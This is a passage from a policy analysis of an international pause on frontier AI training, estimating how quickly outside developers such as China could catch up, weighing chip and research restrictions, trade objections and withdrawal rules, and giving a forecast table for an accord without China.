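If outsiders started four months behind, they would have to slow to a third of their old pace for members to stay ahead through a 12-month pause, and to a sixth for a 24-month pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that under an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

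These figures apply only if members stop improving their models completely. Finke points out that a limit on training computation would not have this effect, because better data and methods would still improve models below the limit. If members progressed at half the old pace while outsiders kept the full pace, the gap would close by half a month every month, and a four-month lag would last eight months. By the time outsiders caught up, both would have more capable models than members had when the limit began.

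The danger may begin only after an outsider passes the point where members stopped. If the dangerous level lies d months of frontier progress beyond that point, an outsider reaches it after (g + d)/r months. With a four-month lag, d = 8 and no slowdown, that takes a year.

How easily members should be able to leave also depends on how fast outsiders could catch up. Finke imagines a weaker outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months and make the departing country give up its AI chips or disable them. Their rule protects the remaining members better, but a government that expected outsiders to catch up in less than a year might refuse to sign an agreement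 that included it.

### Would outsiders slow down by themselves?

Outsiders would probably slow down, because they would have no newer models to copy, no new products showing which ideas worked, and fewer research papers from members to build on. If copying accounts for a share k of their progress and nothing else changes, r falls to 1 − k. Copying would have to account for two-thirds of their progress to cut r to a third, and for five-sixths to cut it to a sixth.

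The slowdown might also come late, because outsiders can still copy the members' existing models unless members restrict access. A halt at the frontier may therefore delay outsiders' progress beyond that point more than it delays their catching up. If outsiders take four months to close a four-month lag and then advance at half the frontier's former pace, they need another 16 months to make the progress the frontier used to make in eight, or 20 months in total.

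Outsiders could also speed up their AI development. Customers who wanted better models could get them only from developers outside the agreement, and investors and researchers might follow those customers. A government that saw a chance to take the lead could spend more on its own developers.

No one has observed r under these conditions, because the leading developers have never all stopped. Open-weight models stayed three or four months behind the leading models for more than two years, so outsiders advanced about as fast as the companies they followed. r was therefore close to 1 while there was a frontier to copy, but this does not show what r would be without one.

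A rough calculation suggests how much a chip ban could add. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that leading developers have increased their training computation four to five times a year. Using the midpoint of 4.5, the combined advance is a factor of about 13.5 a year (3 × 4.5). An outsider whose computing stopped growing, but whose methods improved as before, would advance by a factor of three a year. Because these factors compound, the outsider's pace would be log 3 divided by log 13.5, or about 0.42, of the combined pace.

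At that pace, an outsider four months behind would catch up in nine and a half months. Even a ban that stopped all growth in the outsider's computing would not protect a 12-month pause unless the outsider's methods also improved more slowly. That might happen, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. But the outsider could also move chips from serving customers to training.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips, because better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the number of chips that inspectors have to watch for will fall to a third of the previous year's number each year, until ordinary computers are enough. Restricting research would slow the improvements made in member countries, but it wouldn't bind researchers in a country that stayed out.

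### Objections and replies

A large outsider could retaliate by cutting off materials or customers that members need. In the joining game, equal retaliation raised the tipping point from 30 countries to 65. Belfield replies that China already can't buy the most advanced chips, so his agreement would only add a way to regain access. That is a good answer for chips, provided members keep their promise to restore access, but it doesn't work for a ban on AI-based imports, which would newly penalize exporters in almost every industry.

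Such a ban might also fail in a trade dispute. Trager and colleagues explain that WTO judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder alternative exists. They think AI controls that reduce the risk would probably pass. But a government would struggle to show that a ban contributes to its aim if customs officers could not apply it.

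Some countries would see any such club as unfair. Belfield thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, might object to new conditions on their purchases. Trager and colleagues propose offering poorer members help with monitoring and access to safe AI technology, which would lower the cost of joining, as the Multilateral Fund did for ozone.

Another objection is that a chip ban helps the outsider's own chipmakers. In 2024 Belfield thought that a complete domestic supply chain was years if not decades away and that smuggling was insignificant. Huawei's growing output and later estimates of smuggling make both judgements look too optimistic. Members can control chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, since an outsider can use a machine to make chips for many years. They would also do better to offer access early, because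 the offer loses value as the outsider's own chips improve.

The hardest case is a major power that stays out and leads a rival bloc. Suppose each side cuts off AI trade with countries that choose the other. A smaller country would lose 10 if all its AI trade ended, and would lose 3 by joining the accord, not counting lost trade. If members account for 70% of its AI trade and the rival bloc for 30%, the country loses 7 by staying out and 6 by joining (3 from the accord and 3 in trade with the rival), so it joins. With a 60–40 split, it loses 6 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it stays out. Members need more than 65% of the country's AI trade for it to join. They may have that share for chips, but free Chinese models make it less likely for AI services.

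Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by making the United States and China joint founders, which assumes that the two most difficult members have already agreed. Belfield thinks a bloc of American allies without China is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Trager and colleagues would accept starting with a small group and expanding it later, arguing that it could push others towards a wider agreement. Admitting a major power on easier terms could damage the group's credibility, as India's exemption did in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

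### A forecast for an accord without China

Suppose the United States and its allies agree to stop training more capable models for 12 months, and China stays out. Members keep selling their existing models. They deny China advanced chips and rented computing power, but promise both if it joins. The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and the range for the distance to a dangerous model is only illustrative.

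| Input | Low | Central | High | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag at the start (g), in months | 4 | 6 | 8 | Government tests of the next leading Chinese model on private tasks |
| China's pace after members stop (r) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | Chinese chip output, smuggling and foreign rentals; how much of the lag remains after six months |
| Further distance to a dangerous model (d), in months | 0 | 6 | 12 | Tests of members' best unreleased models |
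| Chance that China joins within the year | 2% | 5% | 15% | China agrees to discuss inspections, or the United States sells chips to another country after it complies |
| Share of lost sales that outsiders would take if members also limited sales | 9% | 34% | 75% | Outsiders' usage records after a member withdraws a model in some countries only |

With the central values, China reaches the members' level after 6/0.7 months, or about eight and a half. This could take as little as four months, with a short lag and no slowdown, or as long as 20 months, with a long lag and a severe slowdown. If every lag and pace within the ranges is equally likely and the two are independent, members have about an 18% chance of still being ahead after 12 months.

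The pause could still serve its purpose after China catches up. With the central values, China would need about 17 months to build a dangerous model if such a model lies six months of progress beyond the members' stopping point. It would need eight and a half months if members stopped only when they had already reached the dangerous level. The distance between the stopping point and the dangerous level affects the result as much as the lag does, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

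The low estimate for joining is based on the ozone case. China took almost four years to join the Montreal Protocol, and India and South Korea took longer, even with trade bans and the Multilateral Fund. An AI accord that needed China to join within a year would have to work several times faster, and the incentive it offered would be chips that China is learning to make itself.

The sales estimate uses the leakage formula from the economic models, with a demand elasticity of 0.5. The low figure assumes that outsiders have 5% of the market and a supply elasticity of 1, the central figure 13% and 2, and the high figure 30% and 5. The estimate would not apply at the start of this pause, because members would have as much to sell as before. Customers would have a reason to switch once Chinese models became better or remained much cheaper at the same quality.

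Members could estimate China's pace during the pause, r, by dividing the reduction in its lag by the months elapsed. If the lag started at six months, then halfway through the year it would be 1.8 months if r were 0.7 and 3.6 months if r were 0.4. That difference of 1.8 months is smaller than the gap of about three months between the British and American estimates for the same DeepSeek model. Using the same private tests throughout would remove some of the error, but members might still have to decide whether to extend the pause before they could tell whether an outsider was catching up quickly or slowly.
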